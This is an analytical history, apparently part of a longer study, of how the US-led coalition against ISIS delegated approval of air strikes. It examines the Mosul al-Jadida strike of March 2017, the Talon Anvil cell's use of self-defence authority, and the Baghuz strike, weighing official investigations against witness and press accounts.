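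In the first year, nearly every strike that put civilians at risk needed approval from the four-star general who headed Central Command in Tampa, Florida. By early 2017 colonels in Iraq could approve strikes, and so could some advisers a few miles from the front. The orders themselves are classified, but officials' statements and later histories give roughly this sequence:

| Date | Who could approve strikes that put civilians at risk |
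|---|---|
| August 2014 to September 2015 | Usually the head of Central Command |
| From September 2015 | The three-star commander of the coalition task force or his deputy, then one-star generals in Baghdad and Erbil |
| About autumn 2016 | Colonels in the Baghdad and Erbil strike cells |
| From 26 December 2016 | Also commanders of some advisory teams near the front |
| Early 2017 | A second directive added to the advisers' powers |

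Throughout 2015 and at least into 2016, the riskiest strikes still went to Central Command or the White House.

The early controls did stop strikes, unlike Rumsfeld's reviews in 2003. Benjamin Lambeth, who also wrote the RAND study of Kosovo, says in *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021) that the White House refused every request to bomb ISIS's stores of cash, for fear of killing civilians. A retired officer told Military Times that soon after the bombing reached Syria in September 2014, commanders had located seven ISIS headquarters buildings in Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, but held off striking all seven because civilians were too close.

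### How an Iraqi request became a coalition strike

The coalition ran most of its strikes from strike cells. *Operation Inherent Resolve* (Hayworth, 2023) traces them to a cell at Baghdad's airport that an American general, Dana Pittard, and an air controller, Wes Bryant, later described in a memoir. The two main cells in Iraq were at the coalition's operations centres in Baghdad and in Erbil, the Kurdish regional capital, and each had about 50 staff (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021, *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, a RAND study). *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) lists intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and weather officers among the staff of such cells. Special operations forces ran smaller cells for Syria, with about 20 people.

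A request often began with an Iraqi unit under fire. It might reach the cell through an American adviser or one of the few Iraqi air controllers the United States had trained. By the battle of Mosul, some units also had tablets for sending coordinates and pictures. The Americans trusted some senders more than others. The Washington Institute, a think tank, complained they relied on only a small number of Iraqi and Kurdish special forces to identify targets. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who oversaw air operations for the coalition's land command, told RAND he had high confidence in coordinates from trained Kurdish observers. He treated reports from units without that training as important but not decisive.

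Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in much of Iraq, explained the next steps to the Los Angeles Times in March 2017. Either a coalition member in the field had to see the target, or the cell had to confirm it with at least two kinds of intelligence from different sources. Staff then searched the area by video for civilians and checked for mosques, schools and hospitals. If a coalition commander approved the strike, an Iraqi officer also had to agree, unless the coalition was defending its own or partner forces. Iraqi generals sat next door to the cells so they could answer quickly, and Uribe said they sometimes refused. An air controller had the final say and could cancel the strike or steer the weapon away if somebody walked into view.

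The required standard was again reasonable certainty. In a declassified report published by Airwars (2022), a British group that monitors civilian harm, the Erbil cell describes a 2016 strike in Mosul on three armed men with a mortar, whom it had identified as ISIS "with a reasonable certainty". The mortar's ammunition exploded and set fire to a building across the street, and staff did not know whether anyone there was hurt.

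A chat log that Khan obtained shows how staff could have good evidence about a target, be fairly sure of it, and still miss the people nearby. On 13 January 2017 a controller and a drone crew, typing to each other from Erbil and Qatar, watched a man fire a rifle on a rooftop in east Mosul. Two men joined him, and another ran in and out of a building. The staff decided that ISIS was using the building and cleared the drone to attack. Three families were downstairs, and eight civilians died.

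### The delegation from Tampa

Supporters of heavier bombing blamed slow approvals for the air campaign's weak start. Lambeth thinks timid early bombing and bad planning prolonged the war by at least two years. In September 2016, The Washington Times reported that about half of all combat missions returned without dropping anything. Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force general who supported Donald Trump, complained to the newspaper that a general in Baghdad had to approve every bomb.

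The figure for unused bombs is weak evidence of excessive caution, because Lambeth himself reports that most missions at first consisted of circling in case friendly troops needed help, whether or not anyone expected fighting below. The RAND researchers, in Hayworth's summary, also doubt that heavy bombing deep inside ISIS territory would have worked in 2014, because the coalition lacked the intelligence to prepare good targets. Approving strikes faster would not have provided that intelligence.

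Strikes on fleeting targets were delayed, though. In September 2015 Central Command received permission to delegate more authority to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the new commander of the coalition task force. He passed some of it on to the one-star generals who oversaw the cells in Baghdad and Erbil.

The change became public in April 2016, when six anonymous defense officials described it to reporters. A coalition spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, confirmed it the next day. He told Military Times that delegation had been gradual. When Central Command had seen the same type of target many times, such as trucks carrying oil for ISIS, it might stop asking to review each one. The rank required to approve a strike depended on how many civilians might be at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that MacFarland or his deputy could now accept risks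 that previously only the head of Central Command could accept.

After fifty convoys, a general in Tampa has little to add on whether an oil truck is a military objective, so it is reasonable to delegate that part of the decision. But nobody can tell from earlier convoys whether the drivers of the next one have fled, as leaflets dropped from aircraft the previous autumn had warned drivers to do.

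The anonymous officials also said that before the change, commanders could accept expected civilian casualties only in very limited cases. Afterwards, they could accept up to ten in several areas. Such an area might be a single city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The most senior of the six said that parts of Ramadi, a city that Iraqi forces retook in late December 2015, had values of ten or more. A machine gun alone in the desert would have a value of zero.

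These limits were mostly lower than in America's earlier wars. The retired officer said that the limit for some targets had been as high as 26 in Iraq during the troop increase that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. Rumsfeld's threshold of 30 in 2003 is less comparable, because the officials in 2016 seem to have been describing what commanders in the region could accept for particular places and targets. They also referred sometimes to casualties and sometimes only to deaths.

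They said that the "vast majority" of strikes were dynamic, without giving a percentage. The number of bombs did not rise steadily as approval moved down. Coalition aircraft dropped 1,685 in March 2015, a record 3,227 in November and 3,139 in December. In March 2016, when delegation had gone further, they dropped only 1,982. They dropped just under 5,700 in November and December 2016 combined, and more than 7,000 in January and February 2017. The fighting on the ground probably explains more of this than the approval rules do, since the later increase came during the battle for Mosul. Monthly totals also don't show how many requests had previously expired while someone waited for an answer.

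### The directive of December 2016

Iraqi forces began their assault on Mosul in October 2016. Two months later, parts of the front had not moved for weeks, and casualties were heavy. The Counter Terrorism Service, Iraq's best troops, lost an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the men it sent into the battle, killed or wounded.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend had replaced MacFarland in August. About a year after the first delegation, according to Lambeth, Townsend gave colonels in the two strike cells the power to approve strikes. Until then, there were too few approving officers to staff the cells day and night.

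On 26 December Townsend issued Tactical Directive 1, which sent more coalition advisers forward with Iraqi brigades. Published descriptions agree that it also let the commander of an advisory team approve strikes, under certain conditions, if the team had its own means of directing them. Earlier in the war those strikes had needed approval from a one-star or even a three-star general, although a lieutenant colonel could already approve a strike to defend troops under fire. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, said in Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) that some troops now had the "ability to call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell".

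The same Associated Press article describes a request made in February 2017. The Iraqi army's 9th Division was advancing towards western Mosul when ISIS mortars fired on it. Brigadier General Walid Khalifa telephoned his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, with the mortars' approximate location. From an abandoned house south of the city, Browning called coalition staff at a second forward base and asked them to find the mortars with surveillance aircraft and destroy them. Previously, he said, such a request "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

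The request skipped a headquarters and Khalifa had named a place, but someone still had to find the mortars from the air before Browning could order a strike.

The directive also changed air strikes less than Dorrian's words suggest. Tarini and colleagues found that advisers mostly used their new power to fire artillery and rockets. The cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes because they could usually do it faster. Forty aircraft might be circling over Mosul at once, with drones below them and shells crossing the same airspace, and a cell with 50 people could clear a path for a strike more quickly than an adviser with two phones. The RAND researchers saw no appreciable effect on the number of air strikes in the battle. The directive may have mattered more in Syria, where one air controller told them that partner forces could not have taken Raqqa without it.

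### A deliberate target becomes a dynamic one

Approval could also get faster without anyone of lower rank gaining new powers, if staff moved a target from one route to the other. The Department of Defense's declassified *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2017) (CIVCAS is short for civilian casualties) contains an example from 14 January 2017.

Intelligence staff had developed two buildings in west Mosul as a deliberate target. They believed ISIS had controlled the buildings since February 2016 and was using them as a headquarters. That day they presented the target to a board under Major General Joseph Martin, the commander of the coalition's land forces. They recommended removing the area from a category whose name is blacked out, "to permit a dynamic strike". Martin agreed without adding any guidance, and the target folder went to the strike cell in Baghdad.

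The cell changed the weapons plan to suit the aircraft available. Observers watched about 45 minutes of video and saw no civilians. An aircraft destroyed both buildings the same day. The United Nations later reported that a strike in west Mosul on that date had killed 19 people and wounded 11. The coalition matched the report to this strike but found too little evidence that any of the casualties were civilians.

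The blacked-out words make it hard to say exactly what the new label changed. Most likely it let the cell use whatever aircraft were overhead instead of waiting for a place in the daily schedule. The strike still had some advantages of the deliberate route, including a target folder and a two-star general's approval. So a "dynamic" target was not always one that staff had found an hour earlier, and the officials' "vast majority" may include other strikes like this one.

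The file gives no reason why the strike could not wait for a longer watch. If ISIS had held the buildings for eleven months, they would probably still have been there the next day. Forty-five minutes of empty street is weak evidence about who was inside a house in a besieged city, where families had good reason to stay indoors.

### Trump and Mattis in 2017

Trump, who had promised to intensify the war, became president on 20 January 2017. The largest known delegation of strike approval to officers near the front had taken place almost four weeks earlier, under Obama. Browning mentioned a second directive, from early 2017, that also helped advisers obtain strikes, but its exact date and terms are unclear.

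In March The Washington Times (2017) reported that Defense Secretary James Mattis was considering looser restrictions, including letting commanders authorise strikes expected to cause more civilian casualties. A Central Command spokesman, Colonel John Thomas, denied that the rules of engagement had changed. The next day Townsend acknowledged "relatively minor adjustments" that Central Command had approved, but denied that they had caused the recent rise in civilian deaths (The Washington Times, 2017). Reporters were asking because a strike on 17 March in the al-Jadida district of Mosul had killed more than 100 civilians.

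Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, thought the new administration had "opened the aperture" by signalling that it would accept riskier strikes. Such a signal could affect decisions even if no written rule changed, because an officer judging whether five expected deaths are excessive will notice what superiors seem to want. In April Trump said he had given the military "total authorization". When TIME asked Townsend in August what difference this had made, he said no increase in authority had significantly changed how the coalition worked. He also said it had "freed us up a bit" to fight more aggressively. Both answers are consistent with a change in attitude under the same written rules.

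### Rank, threshold or evidence

Commanders defended delegation mainly as a way to help partners under fire. Martin called the effect on responsiveness "tremendous" and said it let Iraqi forces fight at a higher tempo. The Associated Press also noted faster Iraqi advances after December, and relatively few Iraqi casualties in the first days of the attack on western Mosul. Those first days were a poor guide, since the west of the city took about twice as long to capture as the east. Townsend made the better argument that when the front stopped moving, the two sides fired explosives at each other across a street for days, with civilians in the houses. A strike that broke the stalemate might kill fewer people than letting it continue. That is plausible, but it depends on who is in the building the coalition hits.

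Officials also insisted that their standards were the same. "This does not translate to more civilian casualties," Warren said in April 2016, but anonymous officials who spoke that week described a greater tolerance for civilian deaths. Warren and the anonymous officials may have been talking about the same orders. If a general in Baghdad who could previously accept no expected civilian deaths may now accept ten, he can approve every strike expected to kill between one and ten civilians himself. Warren could call this delegation, but for people in the target area it meant that strikes which had once needed a four-star general's signature no longer did. The busy headquarters in Tampa had probably never received requests for some of those strikes.

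The dispute of early 2017 involved a similar confusion. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* reported both the official denial and Dorrian's confirmation that the December directive had adjusted the rules. Thomas was defending how the coalition chose and vetted targets, while Dorrian was talking about who could call in a strike.

Human Rights Watch worried instead about how many people examined the evidence. Its Washington director, Sarah Margon, said that letting more troops call in strikes without a cell could mean "less U.S. eyes on the target" and might explain the rising deaths. No official had said that advisers could act on less than reasonable certainty, but that standard does not specify how many people must look or for how long, and an adviser near the front would not have a cell's lawyers and analysts with him. RAND found that the cells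 still approved most air strikes, so Margon's explanation is less convincing for bombs than for artillery.

Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who studied the coalition's casualty records, told Khan that commanders could have used better surveillance and smaller weapons to make the same strikes safer, but instead made attacks in city streets that they might not have attempted before. On his account, the coalition could make many more strikes among civilians while accepting the same risk for each one. That increase would not be apparent from the approving officer's rank or the wording of the standard.

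## The al-Jadida strike in Mosul, March 2017

At 8:24 a.m. on 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in al-Jadida, a district of west Mosul, to kill two ISIS snipers. The house collapsed on the families sheltering inside. The coalition later accepted that at least 105 civilians had died, more than in any other strike it acknowledged during the war.

At first the Iraqi and American accounts conflicted. The Iraqi army's joint command denied that an air strike had killed the families. It said ISIS had rigged all the walls of the house with bombs, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. An Iraqi colonel quoted in IBTimes UK's *US-led coalition air strikes that killed scores of civilians in Mosul* said Iraqi forces had asked the coalition to hit a car bomb, which then destroyed one or two houses. On 28 March Townsend said at a Department of Defense (2017) briefing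 that there was "at least a fair chance" that the coalition was responsible.

Brigadier General Isler led the investigation, and the coalition published a summary in May (Isler, 2017, *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*). He served in the coalition's land command and addressed his report to its head, Major General Martin, so he was not an outsider.

### From an Iraqi observer to the Erbil strike cell

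Troops from Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service asked for the strike. They had held the same line for three days, under daily attack from car bombs and suicide bombers. At about 7 a.m. on 17 March they began a planned advance against an estimated 35 to 40 fighters. During the advance, their observers saw two snipers firing from the upper storey of the house.

The Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved the observers' request for a strike. An Iraqi air controller planned it with coalition advisers, and the request went to the strike cell in Erbil. Staff there looked at intelligence on ISIS in the area, the positions of friendly troops and past reports of where civilians lived. Weapons specialists then compared the available bombs.

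The approving officer, whose name and rank Isler does not give, chose a satellite-guided bomb with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed fuze. Its steel case could get through the roof, and the officer expected the explosion to affect only the upper storey. After the strike, analysts calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building.

The observers spotted the snipers after the advance began at about seven, so less than an hour and a half passed between the first sighting and the explosion. Isler does not say how much of that time the review in Erbil took. The strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements that the coalition carried out for these troops that day, an average of one every 18 minutes over 24 hours. Air Force Times reports that 12 of the 81 were in al-Jadida. The coalition's public log for 17 and 18 March, which Airwars reproduces,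 lists only four "strikes" near Mosul, presumably because it grouped many engagements under each one.

### What brought the house down

Isler concluded that the American bomb set off explosives that ISIS had placed at the back of the upper storey. He estimated that they contained at least four times as much explosive as the bomb, or about 770 pounds.

His best evidence is the position of the damage. The bomb came through the roof near the front of the house, but the crater and the worst structural damage were at the back. Specialists judged that one bomb of that size could not have caused them. Bomb-disposal staff also found traces of nitroglycerin and of PETN, an explosive that ISIS used to link its devices together. Neither matched the contents of the American bomb. The traces are weaker evidence because ISIS had been attacking with bombs nearby every day. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported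 that investigators were still sifting through the rubble 12 days after the strike.

Isler also relied on a next-door neighbour, who said ISIS had told him to move his family north by the morning of 17 March and that it would not be at fault for what happened to them if they stayed. This warning could mean that ISIS planned to have the house destroyed or, equally, that the fighters expected an Iraqi attack.

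Residents rejected most of this. For *Witnesses* (2017), the Associated Press interviewed seven people, including neighbours and people who had been in the house. All said that ISIS had not rigged it with explosives. A man named Khaled, who had sheltered there for two days, asked whether it was logical that he would stay in a house full of explosives. Abdullah Khalil Ibrahim, who lived next door, had visited the evening before and said there were no militants inside.

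Khaled had left on the afternoon of 16 March, and Ibrahim could not know what happened overnight. Isler found that fighters had knocked holes through walls in the area to move between buildings unseen. But Ali Zanoun, who was in the house when the bomb fell, said there had never been armed men there. He spent five days under the rubble beside the bodies of more than 20 relatives. According to the Associated Press, the women crowded into the basement while the men stayed on the two floors above. If so, men were sheltering on the same floor as the snipers and a third of a tonne of explosives. This conflicts with Isler's account, in which the civilians were all on the lower floors.

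They also disagree about the snipers. Residents thought a sniper was unlikely to choose a two-storey house off the main road. Isler agreed that it was a poor position, with taller buildings nearby, but took this as a sign that ISIS was luring the coalition into bombing the house. A simpler possibility is that the fighters were only passing through. An Iraqi security official told the Associated Press that fighters were moving from house to house along the rooftops and shooting as they went. Mahmoud Ismail, who lost 14 relatives, had heard from a neighbour that one fighter fired a few rounds from the roof and ran. Such a fighter might not have known or cared who was below, and people in the basement might never have heard him.

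Isler's account of the physical cause seems more likely. Without it, the crater at the back would need another explanation, such as a second bomb or shell, and Martin said no other strike that day matched the reports of mass casualties. However, the coalition published neither its modelling nor its samples, and Isler did not explain why a bomb meant for snipers in the south-west corner came through the northern part of the roof. His evidence that ISIS set a deliberate trap is much weaker.

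Isler and the residents do agree that the owner of the house, Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, had taken in families whom ISIS had driven from their homes. When asked in March whether ISIS had forced civilians into the building, Townsend had replied, "It sure looks like they were", according to The Washington Times. Isler's finding contradicted the coalition's own commander, which is some reason to trust the investigation.

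### How many people died

The published counts differ partly because they cover different places and days:

| Who counted | Deaths | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi military, at first | 61 | The incident, which it blamed on ISIS |
| Coalition investigation | 105, with 36 more people unaccounted for | The house and the one next door |
| Iraqi civil defence, at first | At least 137 | Bodies at the scene |
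| Iraqi rescue teams, later | More than 200 | Bodies from the surrounding area over several days |
| Local officials and media | 230 to more than 500 | Probably several strikes and other attacks |

Isler confirmed 101 deaths in the house and four next door. If the 36 missing people were also in the house, its toll would be 137, the same as the first civil defence count. This match makes it more likely that they died there, though Isler took the figure of 36 partly from media reports, which may have used the civil defence count.

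Airwars thinks the highest casualty figures may combine several days of violence, and keeps a separate entry for them. The coalition also opened a separate file on them. The U.S. military's *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* shows that staff searched the strike logs for 16 and 17 March and found several strikes near the hospital mentioned in the reports. They closed the file for lack of information, because nobody had given a time of day.

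So 105 is a minimum count of the civilians killed by one bomb, and a poor guide to the number killed across the district. Airwars also records that a strike in al-Jadida on 14 March killed 27 civilians in a building beside an ISIS fighting position, as the coalition later acknowledged.

### Why the investigator found the strike lawful

Isler found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement and the law of war. He reasoned that it met the requirement of distinction because the snipers were shooting at Iraqi soldiers, which made them a valid target. He also accepted that stopping them was necessary, because the Iraqis would otherwise suffer "unacceptable levels of casualties" in taking the district.

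On proportionality, Isler argued that the officer had chosen a bomb and fuze that would kill the snipers while limiting damage to the rest of the house. The officer did not know about the families or the explosives. Isler concluded that nobody in that position could have predicted the civilians' presence or the effect of the second explosion from the information reasonably available.

If those facts are right, the finding on proportionality is sound, because an officer who reasonably expects no civilians in a house may bomb it to stop two snipers. The explosives matter less to this question than the public argument suggests, because an officer who knew that a hundred people were downstairs could hardly have justified the strike by expecting the bomb to damage only a fifth of the building.

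Isler claimed that the officer did not know the families were there and could not have predicted it. Nobody has shown the first claim to be false. The second depends on what the coalition had already seen and what it could still have checked. That question falls under the separate duty to take feasible precautions, but the published summary has headings only for distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

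### What a slower review could have found

Coalition staff would normally have searched the area by video before a strike like this, but that morning they could not. Colonel Joseph Scrocca, a coalition spokesman, told the Associated Press that bad weather had prevented aerial surveillance for the previous two days and that fog prevented it on the day of the strike (Concord Monitor, 2017). The cell had to rely on Iraqi soldiers to report whether civilians were in the house.

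The soldiers had watched the district for three days, but only from one side. In Welna (2017), *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike*, Isler explains that they could see the back of the house, where the snipers were, but not parts of the front, which he calls "blind zones". Their report of no civilians therefore covered only what they could see from behind the house.

Waiting for clear weather might have changed the decision, though another hour with the same information probably would not have. Ahmed Abdul Karim, who was sheltering across the road, told the Associated Press that there were children in the basement and women in the garden. A drone could have filmed people in a garden, and with a dozen families inside and more arriving, someone would probably have come into view within a day. Intelligence staff could also have used the wait to look through older video.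 After the strike, they reviewed more than 700 recordings from a ten-day period.

Staff also had good reasons to suspect that the house was occupied. By Isler's account, coalition surveillance had shown ISIS forcing families out of their homes in the district, and those families would have needed shelter elsewhere. CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017) recounts that the Iraqi government had told the people of west Mosul to stay in their homes. ISIS shot at people who tried to leave. Residents interviewed for Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017) described 15 to 100 people sheltering in a single home. Another neighbour in al-Jadida had more than 100 people in his house on the morning of the strike.

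Isler noted that intelligence overwhelmingly classified the district as ISIS-controlled, but that did not mean civilians had left. The cell also consulted "historical" reports on the population, which could not show where families had moved that week. Planners in 2003 had the same problem with their occupancy figures.

The coalition's strike of 14 March would have been the clearest warning, because it killed families sheltering beside a fighting position in the same district. There is no evidence that the officer in Erbil knew about those deaths three days later. The coalition listed a media report, not its own forces, as its source for them.

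The officer may therefore have had no specific information about this house, while the coalition had plenty of evidence that any house in west Mosul might be full of civilians. Isler's finding largely clears the officer if that evidence never reached the cell in a usable form, but it does not clear the system that supplied the officer's information. An instruction to assume that every house contained civilians would have put the general evidence to use without extra surveillance or time. By May, according to Welna, a US commander said that this was now the assumption in the part of Mosul that ISIS still held.

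### Other ways to stop two snipers

Amnesty International argued that the risk of using a 500-pound bomb against two snipers was "clearly excessive", whether or not ISIS had hidden explosives in the house. Human Rights Watch (2017) also wanted the choice of weapons to take account of how crowded people's homes were. Both organisations object more generally to using bombs this large in crowded districts.

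Amnesty's argument is strong if the officer should have assumed families were inside. Even without a second explosion, the bomb could have killed anyone sheltering on the upper floor. But a smaller weapon might not have saved the people in this house, because its blast might have set off the same explosives if Isler is right about the cause. The size of the bomb mattered much more if the residents are right.

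Isler does not mention any alternative that the staff considered and rejected. The troops might have used their own weapons, screened themselves with smoke or gone around the house, but any of these could have exposed them to fire, and the service had already lost a large share of its men in Mosul. An approving officer in another city had little basis for telling the troops to accept that risk. The officer could have asked whether they could pull back out of the snipers' view until the fog cleared, but no public source shows whether anyone did.

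The more promising alternative was to start the advance on another day. The troops had stayed on the same line for three days, and their commanders chose to attack on a foggy morning after two days without aerial surveillance. Once soldiers were under fire in the street, the officer in Erbil had little time and a good reason to help. Waiting also carried risks, because ISIS was attacking the line several times a day and the weather might not have improved. Still, the decision to attack that morning affected how much the officer could know more than any step in the strike cell did, and Isler does not examine it in his summary.

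### The rules, the aftermath and compensation

The strike came less than three months after the December directive that let some advisers near the front approve strikes. Townsend said the rule changes were not a factor in it, the Los Angeles Times reported. In May the Pentagon maintained that American forces had the same rules of engagement as in the previous autumn.

Human Rights Watch had linked the strike to its concern about the new procedures, and in June it again asked the United States to restore the strike cell's role. But the request for the al-Jadida strike did go through a strike cell, with analysts and weapons specialists, so the removal of that step can't explain what went wrong. It is harder to judge whether the earlier delegation of authority to colonels made a difference, because the rank of the officer who approved the strike is not public. But a general who received the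 same report from the same Iraqi observers would also have seen no civilians.

According to Chappell (2017), Iraqi and American officials said within weeks of the strike that they would slow the offensive and reduce air strikes to limit civilian deaths. A Washington Post report, reprinted by Truthdig as *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul*, cites Airwars data showing that the coalition flew far fewer sorties over the city in April. Isler recommended a team to assess reports of civilian casualties alongside Iraqi civil defence workers, who had recovered the bodies.

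Martin offered condolences when the coalition released the findings, but the United States admitted no wrongdoing and had by then paid nothing to the victims' families. Nuraddin Qablan, the deputy head of the provincial council, demanded that the United States compensate the families and rebuild their homes. In early June a coalition spokesperson told Human Rights Watch that the coalition had received two requests for compensation since the war began in 2014 and made two condolence payments. Ali Idriss, who lived within sight of the ruins, thought an American apology was important, but said justice would be money from the government to rebuild the neighbourhood.

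## Strikes approved as self-defence in Syria

In Syria, a lower-ranking commander could order a strike in self-defence, with much less review beforehand, if an attack on American troops or their partners seemed imminent. This was quicker than going through a strike cell, as the request for the al-Jadida strike did. The main partner was the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance that did most of the ground fighting against ISIS in Syria. In December 2021 The New York Times reported that a secret American cell had classed almost all its strikes as self-defence.

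### What the rule allows

The standing rules of engagement for US forces date from June 2005 and were still in effect in 2020, according to the military lawyers' *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020). The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with many passages blacked out. Under these rules, a unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit, and other American forces nearby, against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one.

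The rules call defending a foreign force "collective self-defense", and only the president or the defense secretary may authorise it. Just Security's *U.S. Military's "Collective Self-Defense" of Non-State Partner Forces* distinguishes this from states' right under the UN Charter to defend one another. The two can overlap, as in June 2017, when the United States shot down a Syrian government aircraft that was reportedly bombing near the SDF. *Self-Defense on Behalf of Non-State Actors* (2021) describes this as the first time a UN member had openly used collective self-defence to justify attacking another state on behalf of a non-state force.

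The rule exists because soldiers under fire, and partners who depend on American aircraft, may be dead before a distant headquarters answers.

American forces were already fighting ISIS and could lawfully attack its fighters even when they posed no immediate threat. Calling a strike self-defence therefore mainly affected who had to approve it and how long that took. The law of war still applied to these strikes. Dave Philipps, one of the Times reporters, explains in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that troops acting in self-defence could skip the usual approval and period of watching the target.

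### How near is "imminent"?

Under the standing rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate or instantaneous", and commanders at any level may decide whether an attack on US forces is imminent. Hostile intent also includes threats to use force to impede the mission of US forces. It is hard to say how far these rules apply to partner forces, because censors removed most of the appendix that deals with them.

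Some flexibility is sensible, since nobody should have to wait for the first mortar shell to land. But the same words can cover situations that are much less urgent. In these invented examples, an SDF company is holding a village:

| What a drone crew sees | When an attack might come | Time for ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-gunner firing at the company | Now | None |
| Fighters setting up a mortar within range | In minutes | Very little |
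| Men loading ammunition onto a lorry ten miles behind the front | Perhaps tonight | Probably enough |
| A suspected command post in a village the SDF plans to attack next week | Next week, if at all | Days |

All four might be lawful targets, but the self-defence rule is meant for the first two. In the last case, the SDF will be in danger only because it plans to advance. If staff can call that strike self-defence, they can say the same of a strike on almost any ISIS target in Syria. They also have a reason to do so, because somebody may refuse the strike or tell them to wait if they use the ordinary approval route.

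A broad reading of self-defence can also affect who looks like an enemy. Gaston (2017) describes how international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to a convoy, ran away or tended irrigation ditches, because troops took this behaviour as a sign of an imminent attack.

### Talon Anvil

The cell that the Times investigated was called Talon Anvil. Philipps and his colleagues Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti spoke to four officials who had dealt with it directly. Other people had watched its strikes on video from bases as far away as Nevada and California, and Philipps says several complained within the military before going to the press.

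About twenty people worked in the cell, most of them soldiers from Delta Force, an elite Army unit that specialises in raids. They took shifts around the clock, first in Iraq and later in Syria. Screens on the walls showed video from as many as a dozen drones. Philipps estimates that the cell launched 80 or 90 percent of strikes, though he has no exact count. He presumably means strikes in Syria, since the cells in Baghdad and Erbil handled most of those in Iraq.

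*NYT: Secret anti-ISIS strike cell showed reckless disregard for civilian casualties*, Quay's summary for The Week, reports that the senior enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty could order a strike. That soldier was often a sergeant first class, several ranks below the colonels who approved strikes in Iraq. These soldiers had years of combat experience but little training in running an air campaign. They typically served in the cell for about three months, and people who worked with them told Philipps that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived.

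According to Philipps, the cell began labelling the "vast majority" of its strikes as self-defence because commanders on the ordinary approval route too often refused or delayed its requests. Quay says almost all of its strikes were labelled this way. Neither gives a percentage, and the strike records that could supply one are secret.

Philipps's most detailed example is a March 2017 strike in Karama, a farming village near the Euphrates that the SDF expected to reach about a week later. Before dawn, the cell told a drone team that it wanted to use every weapon on board that day, then named a building it believed was an ISIS command centre. The team saw nobody moving, picked up no enemy radios or phones, and wanted to watch for a couple of hours, but the cell ordered it to drop a 500-pound bomb at once. Women and children came out of the smoke, and the team counted more than two dozen people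 dead or seriously injured. Central Command told the Times that the strike had never happened.

Philipps does not say whether the cell called this strike self-defence. If it did, the case would be close to the last row of the table. Either way, nothing he describes explains why the bomb could not have been dropped two hours later.

Some pilots objected and refused to drop particular bombs. Intelligence analysts argued with the cell over a secure telephone, but they could only argue, because the cell made the decision. Quay reports that senior intelligence officers in the CIA and the Air Force also came to distrust the cell's methods. Members of the cell apparently turned drone cameras away after a launch to avoid recording civilian deaths.

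Lawrence Lewis, who reviewed civilian casualties for the Pentagon in 2018, told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria had risen every year the cell operated, to about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. More of the fighting in Syria was in crowded towns, which may account for part of the gap, although Lewis could not fully explain it. The figure also doesn't distinguish the effect of the self-defence label from the effects of inexperience or poor intelligence.

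The day after the report appeared, the Pentagon press secretary, John Kirby, would not discuss it or say whether the unit had existed. He said the department took civilian harm seriously and had to "do a better job". Townsend, who had delegated authority to approve strikes in 2016, blamed the deaths on the "misfortunes of war" and denied that he or his troops had been reckless. Neither man addressed the charge about labelling strikes as self-defence. The Times's sources were mostly anonymous, but they worked in different organisations and described similar behaviour, so their general account is fairly credible. The exact share of strikes approved as self-defence remains unknown.

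### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

By March 2019 ISIS held only about a square mile of Syria, on a bend in the Euphrates near the town of Baghuz. Tens of thousands of fighters and family members were living there among tents, trenches and wrecked vehicles.

On 18 March, staff at the air operations centre in Qatar watched the camp through a drone's high-definition camera. By their account, as reported by Philipps, armed men were walking about but nobody seemed to be fighting. Women, children and wounded people lay in rows, wrapped in blankets, behind a sandbank by the river. An American F-15 dropped a large bomb into the middle of them, then two 2,000-pound bombs on the survivors. One analyst typed in the group chat, "we just killed 50 women and children". The staff in Qatar did not know who had ordered the attack until they looked into it and found that it was the special operations force directing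 the ground war.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review of the strike after the Times reported on it in November 2021, and General Michael Garrett, head of US Army Forces Command, led it. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022) describes a more urgent situation. ISIS had launched a successful counterattack, and the SDF asked for defensive air support. The American ground force commander judged that the fighters were showing hostile intent or committing hostile acts. He approved the strikes after others repeatedly confirmed to him that there were no civilians in the strike areas.

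It is less certain what the commander could see. According to *U.S. Covered Up Airstrike in Syria That Killed Scores of Civilians*, a summary of the Times article in the right-wing magazine The New American, his unit relied on a drone with a standard-definition camera, and one of the three bombs weighed 500 pounds. The summary also says the strike came hours after an ISIS attack before dawn was repelled.

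If that timing is right, Garrett and the witnesses in Qatar may both be describing the day accurately, since there could have been a real attack in the morning and a quieter camp later. The standing rules let troops pursue attackers only while they keep committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. It therefore matters a great deal what the armed men were doing in the last few minutes before the strike, but Garrett's summary gives no times.

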